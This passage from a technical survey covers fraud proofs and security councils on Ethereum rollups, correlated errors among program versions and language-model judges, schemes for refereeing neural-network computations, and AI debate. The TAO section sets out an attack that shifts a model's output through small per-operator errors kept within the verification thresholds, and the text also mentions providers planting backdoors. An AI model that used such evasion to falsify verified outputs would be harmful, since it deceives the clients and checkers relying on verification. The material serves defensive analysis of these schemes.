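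On some smaller rollups, no dispute could succeed, so the absence of disputes there is not evidence about fraud proofs. L2BEAT reports that Zora Network's dispute contract refers to a placeholder instead of a real program, so it cannot settle a dispute by execution. On another chain, the program crashes during a dispute because its built-in list of chains does not include that chain. Both chains rely entirely on an approved proposer. In an undated talk, Kiepuszewski of L2BEAT said that OP Mainnet and Base were then the only chains built with Optimism's software that had a proof system.

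### Security councils and upgrade keys

Whoever holds a rollup's upgrade keys can replace its contracts with ones that accept a false state or pay out the bridge's funds directly. On the large rollups, a security council holds these keys or shares them with the project's organisation. Each council member has a signing key, and a fixed number of members must sign before a change takes effect.

Arbitrum's council needs nine of its twelve members and can upgrade any contract immediately in an emergency. On 21 April 2026, it used this power to move 30,766 ether that an attacker had stolen from KelpDAO, a separate project. The Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes the procedure:

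1. The council replaced the contract through which Ethereum users send transactions to the rollup. The new version could send a transaction in another person's name.
2. It sent a transaction in the attacker's name that transferred the ether to an address the attacker did not control.
3. It restored the original contract.

All three steps took place in a single operation. Fraud proofs enforce the rollup's rules, and the council changed those rules for one transaction. Validators had no grounds for a dispute, because the transaction came through the official contract and the rules required them to execute it. Most replies on the Foundation's forum welcomed the rescue, but several asked for written rules on when the council may act.

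The council has also repaired bugs. In October 2025, a transaction on a test network triggered a fault in Stylus, the part of Arbitrum that runs contracts compiled to WebAssembly. The Arbitrum Foundation traced the fault to a difference between the stack depths that the node and the virtual machine supported. The council upgraded the live networks within about two hours of being notified. An earlier emergency upgrade dealt with an instruction so underpriced that an attacker could have overloaded the chain with stored data.

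In May 2026, the council fixed a flaw that would have let anyone remove the token holders' ability to upgrade the contracts. An attacker's message would have waited a week in the withdrawal queue before taking effect, and the Arbitrum Foundation noted that the council could have intervened in that time. The challenge window was useful here even though no claim was false and nobody needed a fraud proof.

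On OP Mainnet, an upgrade requires approval from ten of the council's thirteen members and from the Optimism Foundation. The Foundation can pause withdrawals by itself, but the pause ends after three months unless the council extends it, and the council can take this power away (L2BEAT, *OP Mainnet*). On Base, an upgrade requires approval from eight of eleven council members and from a group run by Coinbase.

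A council is more dependable when a proof system works alongside it. Without one, the council has to notice and block every false state. If that takes nine of twelve signatures, an attacker only has to bribe four members to do nothing. With a working proof system, the attacker has to persuade nine members to sign a harmful upgrade. Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication, gives this argument for L2BEAT's decision to require proof systems of projects it lists as rollups.

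### L2BEAT's stages

L2BEAT grades how far a rollup still depends on such people. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed the scale in November 2022, and L2BEAT introduced it in June 2023. L2BEAT's *Stages Framework* sets these main requirements:

- *Stage 0.* The rollup posts its data and state commitments on Ethereum and has a proper proof system. If it uses fraud proofs, at least five outsiders can submit them.
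- *Stage 1.* Apart from bugs, only someone who controls at least 75% of the security council can block withdrawals indefinitely or push through a false one. Anyone else who upgrades the contracts must give users seven days to leave.
- *Stage 2.* Anyone can submit a fraud proof. Users have at least 30 days to leave before an unwanted upgrade, and the council can act only on errors that a contract has detected.

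In autumn 2026, L2BEAT placed all three large rollups at Stage 1. The table combines its profiles with the amounts in L2BEAT's *Value Secured* for 24 October 2026:

| | Base | Arbitrum One | OP Mainnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes open to anyone since | October 2024 | February 2025 | June 2024, with a break from August to September |
| Method now | Validity proof against a false claim | Bisection | Bisection |
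| Time to leave before an ordinary upgrade | None | 10 days | None |
| Time to leave before an emergency upgrade | None | None | None |
| Total value | $14.94 billion | $10.11 billion | $1.77 billion |
| Value in the rollup's own bridge | $2.73 billion | $3.31 billion | $1.14 billion |
| Bridge's share of the total | 18% | 33% | 64% |

Base opened its disputes in October 2024 and added a security council in April 2025. Its bisection system ran for about 19 months, until Base switched to other kinds of proof in May 2026.

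The proofs protect much less than the total value on the rollups. They prevent false withdrawals from a rollup's own bridge on Ethereum. Other tokens, such as some dollar-backed coins, are issued directly on the rollup or arrive through other companies' bridges, and their backing depends on the issuers or those bridges. The three rollups hold $26.8 billion, or 87% of the value on all rollups, but only $7.2 billion of it (about 27%) is in their own bridges and therefore protected by a permissionless proof. The two that still use bisection hold $4.5 billion in their bridges, about 14% of the value on all rollups.

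The totals can also change a lot while the amounts in the bridges change little. On 13 July 2026, L2BEAT put Arbitrum One's total at $17.4 billion, $7.3 billion more than in October. Over the same period, the amount in its own bridge rose from $2.98 billion to $3.31 billion.

L2BEAT warns that its stages measure decentralisation, not security. Suppose a rollup has a 2% chance per year of a serious bug and a 0.1% chance that its council turns dishonest. If the council would always catch the bug in time, removing its powers raises the yearly risk from 0.1% to 2%. A team should therefore give up control only once bugs are less likely than abuse. Optimism's flaws in 2024 show that bugs can still be much more likely than abuse in a newly opened system.

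### Three explanations for a quiet record

Few disputes are known, perhaps because bonds and the certainty of losing deter attackers, because nobody has seriously considered an attack, or because trusted operators have kept the rollups safe. Only trusted operators could post claims until the systems opened to outsiders, so the record from those years is not evidence that outsiders were deterred.

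Operators still seem to post most state claims. Claims on OP Mainnet in 2024 followed the same hourly rhythm before and after the switch to OP Labs' own proposer, which suggests that one automated proposer had posted most of them all along. On Base, L2BEAT recorded no state updates for 23 hours and 21 minutes on 8 and 9 October 2026, although they normally come about every 48 minutes. Anyone may propose a state on Base with a validity proof, but nobody did so during the gap. Outsiders may have expected a quick repair, so this does not show that they would have let a gap last a week.

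No one attacked Optimism's flawed system during the two months it was open, but this is hard to attribute to deterrence by a sound protocol, because an attacker who knew of the flaws might have won a dispute. Potential attackers may have been deterred because they did not know of the flaws, or they may have known but expected the Foundation to cancel a false claim.

Comparing the sizes of the bonds could help separate these explanations. At the ether price used earlier, a false claim costs about $205 on OP Mainnet and $9.2 million on Arbitrum One. If bonds are the main deterrent, OP Mainnet should see far more failed false claims from strangers than Arbitrum One, provided that its bridge is as attractive a target. If neither system has any, the bonds are probably not the reason for their absence. Failed claims followed by attempts to withdraw money would be the clearest evidence that attackers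 try and the system stops them.

Deterrence also requires someone to be watching. Lee's random attention tests would measure how many validators respond, and how quickly. A rollup's developers could learn more from unannounced drills, in which they post a false claim, with the council ready to cancel it, and record whether an independent validator challenges it and carries the dispute to the end. If only the operator's own validator responded, the rollup would depend on the operator even though its rules let anyone challenge a claim.

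Drills cannot show how hard a real attacker would try. Finding out requires a valuable target that no council can rescue. L2BEAT lists a Cartesi rollup named Honeypot, but it held only about $1,000 in October 2026, too little to attract a serious attack. L2BEAT also shows billions of dollars in the bridges of Arbitrum One and OP Mainnet, but councils can intervene there, so even a long period without theft would not show whether the fraud proofs or the councils had kept attackers away.

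## The one-honest-server assumption and shared errors

Validators and councils can stop a false result only if somebody notices that it is false. Every dispute design described above promises a correct outcome if one server is honest, but that server needs more than good intentions. It has to do five things, and each can fail for one server or for all of them at once:

| The server must | One server fails if | All servers fail together if |
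|---|---|---|
| Compute correctly | Its hardware is faulty | They run the same faulty program |
| Watch for claims | It is offline | Each operator relies on the others |
| Hold the data | It missed a batch | Someone withholds the batch |
| Afford the dispute | Its operator is short of money | The attacker can outspend them all |
| Reach the referee in time | Its connection fails | Block producers censor every fraud proof |

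Suppose a server meets each of the five conditions 99% of the time and the conditions fail independently. It then meets all five 95% of the time, and three such servers all fail in about one dispute in 8,500. Adding servers makes that coincidence rarer but doesn't prevent the events in the last column. A faulty program is also the hardest failure to notice, because its operator sees nothing unusual, whereas operators can see when they lack data or money.

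### When all the servers agree

A referee checks the servers' work only when their results differ. If all the servers run a program with the same bug, they compute the same wrong state, and nobody opens a dispute. A single fault that makes several servers wrong in the same way is a common-cause error.

Take servers that each err in 1% of runs. If their errors are independent, three servers are all wrong once in a million runs. Now suppose that a tenth of each server's errors come from a cause common to all. That cause alone makes every server wrong once in 1,000 runs:

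| Servers | All wrong, independent errors | All wrong, a tenth of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 10^20 | 1 in 1,000 |

When servers share errors, a second server still helps a lot, but a third adds almost nothing. The table understates the difference between shared and independent errors, because servers that err independently often give different wrong answers, which at least starts a dispute.

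### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Engineers faced this problem long before blockchains. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and a system runs all the versions and takes the majority output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently.

Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million more tests and compared the outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

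Six of the versions never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent. One version failed 2,297 times and another, written at a different university, failed 936 times. They would have shared about two failures by chance, but they shared 325. Some of the shared faults were gaps in reasoning. For example, more than one student forgot that three points also lie on a line when the angle at the middle one is 180 degrees.

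At most eight of the 27 versions failed on any one test, so a client with all of them would always have had at least one correct answer. With only the pair above, it would have had none on 325 inputs.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the program was small, the development casual and the testing inadequate. They pointed to their own six-version experiment, in which only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their critics had counted identical faults without testing whether failures coincided, and that different faults can cause failures on the same input. They also cited a NASA study of 20 programs, developed by methods close to the critics' own, that also rejected the hypothesis that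 versions fail independently.

In their reply, Knight and Leveson argue convincingly that the versions did not fail independently, but N-version programming can still be useful, and they did not claim otherwise. In their data, a majority of three versions failed on about 40 tests in a million, compared with 700 for a single version. If the failures had been independent, the majority would have failed on about one.

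Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They obtained 48 acceptable versions in three programming languages, using models from several developers. Two or more versions failed together on 429 of a million tests, against 115 expected. Many versions used the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing those points. There were 158 pairs of versions from different agents in which both versions failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs the two versions failed on exactly the same inputs.

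Majority voting among three versions cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues present as strong evidence for the method. But one bad version caused more than half of all the failures, and any two better versions can outvote it. Voting protected much less against the shared mistakes, which still made some groups of three fail 419 times.

### Client diversity on Ethereum

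Ethereum's nodes run several independently written programs, called clients, so that a bug in one doesn't necessarily stop the network. Two test network failures in 2025 show how far this client diversity helps.

On 24 February, developers activated an upgrade on the Holesky test network. Galaxy's *Ethereum All Core Developers Execution Call #206 Writeup* reports that three of the five client teams had not set the correct address for the validator deposit contract. Geth, Nethermind and Besu therefore accepted an invalid block, while Erigon and Reth rejected it, according to EtherWorld's *Aftermath of Holesky Testnet Incident*. Most validators ran the three faulty clients and voted for the invalid chain. The network then could not finalise blocks for a long period, according to Sigma Prime's *The Pectra Holesky Incident*.

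On 5 March, the same upgrade disrupted another test network, Sepolia. Sepolia's deposit contract produced an extra record the clients did not expect, and nodes began to produce empty blocks. *Sepolia Pectra fork incident recap* (van der Wijden, 2025) traces the problem to the rule for reading deposits in EIP-6110, a specification the clients share. The Ethereum Foundation's *sepolia pectra incident* (2025) told operators of all five clients to upgrade.

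Developers said that both faults depended on how the test networks were set up and could not occur on the main network. The difference between them still matters for refereeing. On Holesky, a client that queried one Geth server and one Reth server would have seen a disagreement. On Sepolia, the error was in a rule that every team had followed, so having five separate programs offered little protection.

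Most rollups have less room for diversity than Ethereum. Unlike Specular, Cannon requires all honest servers in a dispute to run the same compiled program, so they share any bug in it. Optimism's answer was to have more than one proof program. In 2023 it said that Stage 2 "requires multiple implementations of the fault proof", according to Blockworks' *So your layer-2 is ‘secured by Ethereum’*.

### One veto or a majority

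A contract with several proof systems needs a rule for what to do when they disagree. Suppose it has three, each of which wrongly approves a false state 1% of the time and fails to approve a correct one 5% of the time, for instance because it is offline. If those 5% failures are independent, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | False state accepted, independent errors | False state accepted, a tenth of errors shared | Correct state blocked |
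|---|---|---|---|
| All three must approve, so any one may block | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 14% |
| Two of three must approve | 0.03% | 0.12% | 0.7% |
| One approval is enough | 3% | 2.8% | 0.01% |

Giving each system a veto is about 300 times safer than a majority vote if the systems' errors are independent, but only slightly safer if a tenth of the errors are shared. Even then, a veto still blocks correct states 20 times as often as a majority vote. Whether a veto is worthwhile therefore depends on how different the systems are and how much harm a stoppage does.

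Knight and Leveson mention two systems in which stopping is safe. The Airbus A310's flap control runs two programs and disconnects if their outputs differ for too long, after which the crew can land using backup procedures. Swedish railway signals around Gothenburg turned red when two programs disagreed. A rollup that stops accepting states keeps its funds safe in the same way, but users cannot withdraw until someone repairs it.

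With fraud proofs, any validator can block a claim, but only until the referee decides who is right. There is no such referee when two proof systems conflict, so Base disables a system that contradicts itself and waits for a repair.

In *A simple L2 security and finalization roadmap*, Buterin proposes a majority rule among a fraud-proof system, a validity proof and a TEE. If the validity proof and the TEE agree, the rollup can accept a state without waiting for the challenge window. CryptoSlate's *Vitalik proposes new roadmap for Ethereum to enhance L2 security, finality* argues that fraud proofs and validity proofs are very unlikely to share a vulnerability because they rest on different mathematics. This is a good argument about the proof systems themselves, but if all three systems run the same rollup program, they will all confirm that program's mistakes.

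### Language models that make the same mistakes

A client can also ask language models from several companies the same question. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The rate was 60% across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions on the Helm leaderboard, compared with 33% for random guesses. For 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random guesses.

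Models from the same developer agreed more on their errors, by about 7 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2 on Helm. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different developers. A client that chooses the best model from each company may therefore get less diversity than it expects.

Later work supports this. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. On 400 pairs from the RewardBench dataset, each judge was right 91–93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. In a larger group of leading models, the errors of judges from different companies were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models.

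The average correlation ρ between judges' errors shows how much information k judges provide. It is equivalent to that of

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families, which makes them worth 2.2 independent judges. Even an unlimited number with that correlation would be worth only 2.6. The models had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 29 of those, and a client that investigates only disagreements would have accepted all 29. Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings.

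Refereeing could still do much better than voting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) finds that models that miss a question choose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. But at least one model was right on 98.4%, so a referee that could check each disputed answer would get close to that figure. It could not correct the other 1.6%, which every model got wrong. However, a dispute over a legal question can't be reduced to a single machine step for the referee to execute.

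### Audits, planted errors and rewards for dissent

Similar models share errors, so a client can reduce the overlap by mixing strong models with weak ones. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of independent judges to 3.8, although the mixed group voted less accurately than GPT, Claude and Grok alone. Weaker servers are more useful when a referee decides than when the majority does, because one correct dissenter is enough if the referee can check its answer.

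The client can find errors on which all the servers agree by randomly choosing some undisputed results and recomputing them in full. If a shared error makes one result in 1,000 wrong and the client audits 1% of results, it finds one error per 100,000 tasks on average, after accepting about 99 others. The client must also use a different program for the audit, or it will repeat the error.

Audits cannot establish that errors are extremely rare. It takes about 3,000 clean audits to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one result in 1,000 is wrong, and about three billion for one in a billion. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude for similar reasons that no experiment can justify assuming independent failures at such levels. Even a correct estimate may be of little use against an attacker, who can design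 transactions to trigger a bug that affects only one random input in a billion.

Planted errors, which Truebit uses to pay checkers, show whether anyone is checking and can reveal which known mistakes a group of servers tends to miss together. They cannot reveal a mistake that nobody has thought of, because whoever plants an error must already know the correct answer.

Rewards for dissent work well against deliberate collusion, since a colluding server's operator knows that the agreed answer is false. With a shared bug, nobody knows the answer is wrong, and even someone who finds the bug may lose the dispute. For example, the faulty compiler described earlier turns "add 1" into "add 2", so a validator that correctly adds 1 would forfeit its bond. Any reward for finding such errors therefore has to come from outside the dispute, from people who compare the program with its specification.

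## Refereeing neural-network computations

Shared bugs can make dishonest or faulty servers agree, but two honest servers that run the same neural network on the same input can get slightly different results.

A client that rents computing power for a neural network cannot see what the provider runs. The provider may substitute a smaller model, store the weights with fewer digits, or stop training early. A malicious provider may plant a backdoor. Refereeing can show that the stated model ran on the stated input, or that training followed the stated program, but not that the answer is true or that the model is good. If a correctly trained model recommends the wrong dose of a drug, the honest server returns that dose and wins any dispute about it.

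A validity proof could show the same thing with a single server, but *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) puts the work of proving at no less than 10,000 times that of running the program. For a network with 125 million parameters, proving a single run took over a minute.

### Why honest servers disagree

Computers store most fractions inexactly and round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Multiplying two large matrices takes thousands of additions for each number in the result. A graphics processor (GPU) divides these additions among many threads, and different GPU models divide them differently. Even the same GPU can give different last digits on two runs.

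Even a small difference in results changes the hash. Suppose servers A and B both run a model correctly on different GPUs. Bisection leads the referee to the first operation on which their results differ. The referee carries out that operation in one particular order, and if that is A's order, it rejects B. In *Game of Coding*, Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali (2026) therefore consider optimistic verification incompatible with approximate computing. Rollups avoid the problem with deterministic virtual machines, but these execute one instruction at a time and cannot use a GPU.

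### Verde: fixing the order of additions

Verde keeps the one-honest-server assumption and makes all honest servers produce identical digits. Suppose two servers disagree about the result of 8,000 training steps:

1. Each server has saved 20 evenly spaced checkpoints and sends their hashes. The referee finds the first stretch of 400 steps in which the servers diverge.
2. The servers rerun that stretch with a checkpoint every 20 steps, and then rerun 20 steps with a checkpoint after each. This leaves one disputed training step.
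3. A training step consists of many operators, such as matrix multiplications. For each operator, the servers send a hash that covers its type, inputs and outputs. The Merkle root of these hashes must match the commitment from the previous stage, so a server cannot change its account.
4. The referee takes the first operator on which the hashes differ. If the servers disagree about which operator belongs there, it consults the client's model. If they disagree about an input, it asks for proof of where the input came from. If they disagree about the output, it runs the operator itself.

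With 20 checkpoints, each server reruns 420 steps, about 5% of the training. For a model with 8 billion parameters, these checkpoints take up a few hundred gigabytes. With 100 checkpoints, each server reruns only about 1% of the training, but the checkpoints take up several terabytes of storage. The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources that the model requires. These are estimates, since Arun and colleagues did not time a full dispute.

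They did measure the cost of identical digits. Their library, RepOps, calculates the numbers in a matrix product in parallel but adds the terms of each number in a fixed order. Compared with ordinary GPU code, it took this much longer:

| GPU | Model | Running | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| T4 | DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | 74% | 258% |
| T4 | Llama-1B | 218% | 374% |
| A100, 40 GB | DistilBERT | 84% | 312% |
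| A100, 40 GB | Llama-1B | 58% | 67% |
| A100, 80 GB | Llama-8B | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

The client also has to pay two servers. Running Llama-8B twice with RepOps costs about four times as much as one ordinary run, and the worst case in the table 9.5 times as much. Both are still far cheaper than a validity proof.

RepOps supports only 32-bit numbers and a single GPU, whereas developers commonly use lower precision and increasingly train models on many GPUs. The measurements are therefore little help in estimating the overhead of refereeing the largest training runs. Servers that are in the same data centre, or that share a bug in RepOps, can also fail together. A smart contract cannot yet act as the referee, because Ethereum has no floating-point instructions.

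Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh proposed another way to get identical digits. Servers calculate with 64-bit numbers, round the results to 32 bits, and record which way they rounded when either direction was possible. According to Arun and colleagues, training this way takes only 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as ordinary training, but produces 18 MB of records per step for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It also fails if an error spreads beyond the extra digits.

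### opML: a model inside a virtual machine

*opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) replaces floating-point numbers with fixed-point ones, which are whole multiples of a small unit. In thousandths, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 become 100, 200 and 300, which add up to 600 in any order. This makes the model somewhat less accurate. opML can also use a software library that performs each floating-point operation identically on every machine, but then the servers must add numbers in the same order.

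Like Arbitrum, opML compiles the same source code twice, and one version, in MIPS instructions, is used for disputes. The MIPS machine can hold only 4 GB, while a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters takes about 26 GB, so the machine fetches parts of the model by their hashes when it needs them.

A dispute has two phases. The servers first bisect over the model's operators, which they can run on GPUs, and then over the MIPS instructions of one operator. If a model has 1,000 operators with a billion instructions each, the first phase takes 10 rounds and the second takes 30. A validity proof shows that the second phase starts from the state on which the servers agreed in the first.

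Conway and colleagues say that opML can run the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on an ordinary PC with 32 GB of memory and no GPU, but they report no measurements of running time, overhead or dispute cost. Their security argument requires one honest validator, available data and no censorship. Dishonest challengers can still dispute a correct result one after another, so the delay grows with the number of challengers. BoLD and Dave were designed to prevent this kind of delay.

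opML uses the random tests of Mamageishvili and Felten to keep validators checking results. Conway and colleagues estimate that the tests cost "only" $0.002 for an answer that costs $0.001 to compute. That is twice the cost of the answer, and it excludes the validator's own computation.

### TAO: accepting small differences

Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, let servers use ordinary GPU code and accept results that differ slightly. TAO has two tests for the output of an operator. The first is a bound derived from the rules of floating-point arithmetic. If a server adds n numbers x₁ to xₙ whose exact sum is s, its result ŝ satisfies

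|ŝ − s| ≤ γ(|x₁| + … + |xₙ|), with γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u),

where u is the largest relative error of one rounding, or 2^−24 for 32-bit numbers. For 4,096 numbers of size 1, the bound allows an error of 1.0, even if positive and negative terms cancel and the true sum is zero. A tighter version assumes that rounding errors are independent and zero on average. It allows an error of about 0.06 and holds with a probability of at least 99.93%. That probability applies to a single sum, though, and an operator may calculate millions.

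For the second test, Yao and colleagues ran each model on 50 inputs and four types of GPU, recorded how far each operator's outputs differed, and set thresholds at three times the largest differences. For language models, these thresholds are 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the derived bounds.

A challenger reruns the model and opens a dispute if the outputs differ by more than the thresholds. The proposer divides the operators into consecutive parts, the challenger picks the first part whose outputs differ by more than the thresholds, and they repeat this until one operator is left. The proposer loses if it cannot supply a validity proof that this operator's output lies within the derived bound. If the output is within the bound, a committee reruns the operator and votes on whether the output meets the measured thresholds.

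One honest challenger is no longer enough, because the committee needs an honest majority. A corrupt majority could approve any output within the derived bound or convict an honest proposer.

Yao and colleagues tested an image classifier (ResNet-152), an image generator (Stable Diffusion v1-5) and two language models (BERT-large and Qwen3-8B). Qwen3-8B took 0.3% longer to run with the settings TAO requires. Disputes took 11 to 13 rounds with two parts per round, and used about 2 million gas. The challenger did as much computation as 0.39 to 1.24 runs of the model. Honest runs on 1,000 inputs caused no disputes.

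Even an undisputed answer uses 226,000 gas. At a gas price of 1 gwei and $2,560 per ether, this costs $0.58, hundreds of times the $0.001 that Conway and colleagues assume for computing an answer. Ethereum is therefore too expensive to use as a referee for ordinary queries, but TAO can also use a trusted central coordinator.

### How far an attacker can move the output

A dishonest proposer could make many small changes that each pass the tests and together change the answer. Yao and colleagues tried this themselves, assuming an attacker who knows the model, the input and all the thresholds. The attack adds small errors to the outputs of many operators and adjusts them step by step to raise the score of a chosen wrong answer, while keeping every error within the limits. This table gives the highest success rate for any group of target answers:

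| Model | Measured thresholds | Derived bound, tighter version | Derived bound, strict version |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0% | 0% | 58.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 2.4% | 12.6% |

The attacks on the measured thresholds failed even when Yao and colleagues tripled the thresholds. The strict bound is too loose to use alone, and the committee's tighter test is necessary for language models.

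However, the 0% depends on how they chose the targets. They ranked the possible answers by how far each scored below the model's own choice, divided them into five groups, and drew one target at random from each. A language model chooses each token, a word or part of a word, from many thousands, so a random target rarely scores close to the model's choice. Even in the nearest group for Qwen3-8B, the targets were about 18 points behind on average. The attack closed 0.77 points of this gap under the measured thresholds and 2.05 when the thresholds were tripled.

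A gap of 0.77 points makes the model's first choice about 2.2 times as likely as the rival, and a gap of 2.05 points makes it about 7.8 times as likely. An attacker could therefore probably reverse some close choices without exceeding the thresholds. The experiment hardly tested this case. One changed token, such as "no" instead of "yes", can alter everything the model writes afterwards. Yao and colleagues suggest a fixed rule for choosing between nearly tied tokens. This would settle very close choices, but an attacker could still move a gap across the cutoff that defines a near-tie.

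TAO protects better against providers who only want to save money. Running a smaller model or storing the weights with fewer digits typically produces errors far outside even the derived bounds. If someone checks 5% of answers, a fine of just over 20 times the provider's saving deters this. Yao and colleagues argue that precise attacks cost more to compute than the fee for the task, but they don't count what the attacker gains from the altered answer.

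The thresholds also depend on the hardware and software. Honest results from a new GPU or software version may exceed them, so someone has to measure the differences again. Challengers need the model's weights, which rules out most commercial models unless the provider gives authorised checkers access.

### Claims about commercial use

All these measurements come from the systems' own developers. The March 2026 version of *Refereed Learning* mentions that a refereed-delegation protocol is in commercial use and cites *Verde*. *Fortytwo* (2025) reports that ORA, whose service supplies AI outputs to smart contracts, has used opML for millions of answers without a successful attack. This claim is second-hand, and we can't tell from the number of answers how many were checked or whether an attack would have been profitable.

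*Fortytwo* also considers the usual seven-day challenge period too long for most applications. A contract that pays out money based on an answer has to wait for the period to end, although a person can read the answer at once and have the provider fined later.

### Choosing the better of two models

A model may be run correctly and still be a poor one. *Refereed Learning* describes how a weak learner can use two competing provers, one of them honest, to find out which of two models is more accurate. The learner can query the models but need not know how they work. For example, the models might predict how proteins interact, and checking a prediction might take an expensive laboratory experiment.

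Let a model's loss be the probability that it is wrong on a random input. With high probability, the learner chooses a model whose loss is at most 1 + ε times the better model's loss. If ε is 0.1 and the better model errs once in a billion inputs, the chosen model errs at most 1.1 times in a billion. If some errors are worse than others, the factor is 3 + ε. The learner must check at most one fact itself, such as the result of one experiment. With a single prover, it would need the true answer for almost every possible input.

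The protocol works as follows:

1. Only inputs on which the models disagree can show which is better. These may be too rare to find by random sampling, so the learner asks the provers how many there are.
2. One prover states the total and the number in each half of the input space. If the total is false, at least one half is false too, and the other prover points to it. They keep halving until a single input is left, which the learner can check.
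3. To draw a random sample, the learner picks a number, say 37, and asks for the 37th input on which the models disagree. It uses the same counting procedure to confirm that exactly 36 come before it.
4. The provers report the true answers for the sampled inputs, and the learner chooses the model with fewer errors. As described earlier, one check is enough to settle any contradictions between the provers.

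The second step bisects over inputs instead of computation steps. The learner makes only one check, but the provers must still know the true answer for every sample, and the protocol needs more than 20,000 samples for ε = 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure.

*Refereed Learning* also proves limits on any such protocol. Suppose the learner accepts a loss up to η above the better model's. If it can only get random examples with their true answers, or does not know how likely each input is, it needs at least 1/η examples, so a guarantee with η = 0 is impossible.

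The provers' work can be enormous. Suppose the models take d-bit inputs, each outputs "yes" on only one secret input, and one of the models is always right. To tell which model is right, a prover has to find one of the secret inputs, and for d = 100 there are about 10^30 inputs to search. Seeing the models' code does not help in general, because a fast method for finding such inputs from code would also solve problems that computer scientists believe take exponential time. The provers can work efficiently if each model depends on only a few known bits of the input, or if the learner accepts an additional error η. In the second case, the number of queries they make to each model grows in proportion to 1/η instead of 2^d.

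## Parallels with AI debate

In refereed learning, a single experiment can settle the last disagreement, but many questions have no such test. Deciding whether a draft law has a loophole, for example, takes human judgement, and the draft may be too long for one person to assess. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems for such questions by having two of them argue before a weaker judge.

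In AI debate, two AI systems play a zero-sum game in which both see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday, and system A says Alaska while system B says Bali. A objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and B replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to assess this last point instead of comparing everything about the two places. The method assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues say only experiments can confirm this for a given setting.

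### Narrowing a false count to one number

Debaters can narrow some factual disputes by bisection. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose B says that there are 19 primes from 1 to 64, and A says that there are 18. In each round, B gives a count for each half of the disputed range, and A picks the half it considers wrong:

| Round | Disputed range | B's counts for the two halves | Half that A disputes |
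|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–64 | 11 and 8 | 33–64 |
| 2 | 33–64 | 4 and 4 | 49–64 |
| 3 | 49–64 | 2 and 2 | 49–56 |
| 4 | 49–56 | 1 and 1 | 49–52 |
| 5 | 49–52 | 0 and 1 | 51–52 |
| 6 | 51–52 | 1 and 0 | 51 |

The judge confirms that each pair of counts adds up to B's earlier figure, then tests 51. It equals 3 × 17, so it is not prime and B loses. The judge has tested one number instead of 64. As in Truebit's verification game, one side supplies all the figures and the other only points to an error.

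Irving and colleagues apply the same halving to a long simulation until the debaters disagree about a single step. This is very close to the search by Canetti and colleagues, and it too requires the simulation to be deterministic. The parts of the two methods correspond as follows:

| Refereed delegation | Debate |
|---|---|
| Servers | Two AI systems, often copies of the same model |
| Referee | A human judge or a weaker model |
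| State commitments | Statements on the record |
| Bisection | One debater divides its claim and the other picks a part to dispute |
| One-step proof | A claim simple enough for the judge to assess |
| Bond | Reward during training |

### What the complexity results assume

A judge working alone in polynomial time can decide the problems in P. If an AI system proposes an answer with evidence for the judge to check, the judge can decide those in NP. Each further reply extends this range, and Irving and colleagues show that a polynomial number of statements is enough for all of PSPACE. Other versions of the game go further:

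| Game | Class | Plain meaning | Special assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | PSPACE | Problems that need a moderate amount of memory, though perhaps exponential time | Both debaters see every message |
| Refereed game with private coins | EXP | Problems that a computer can solve in exponential time | The referee can question each debater without the other seeing |
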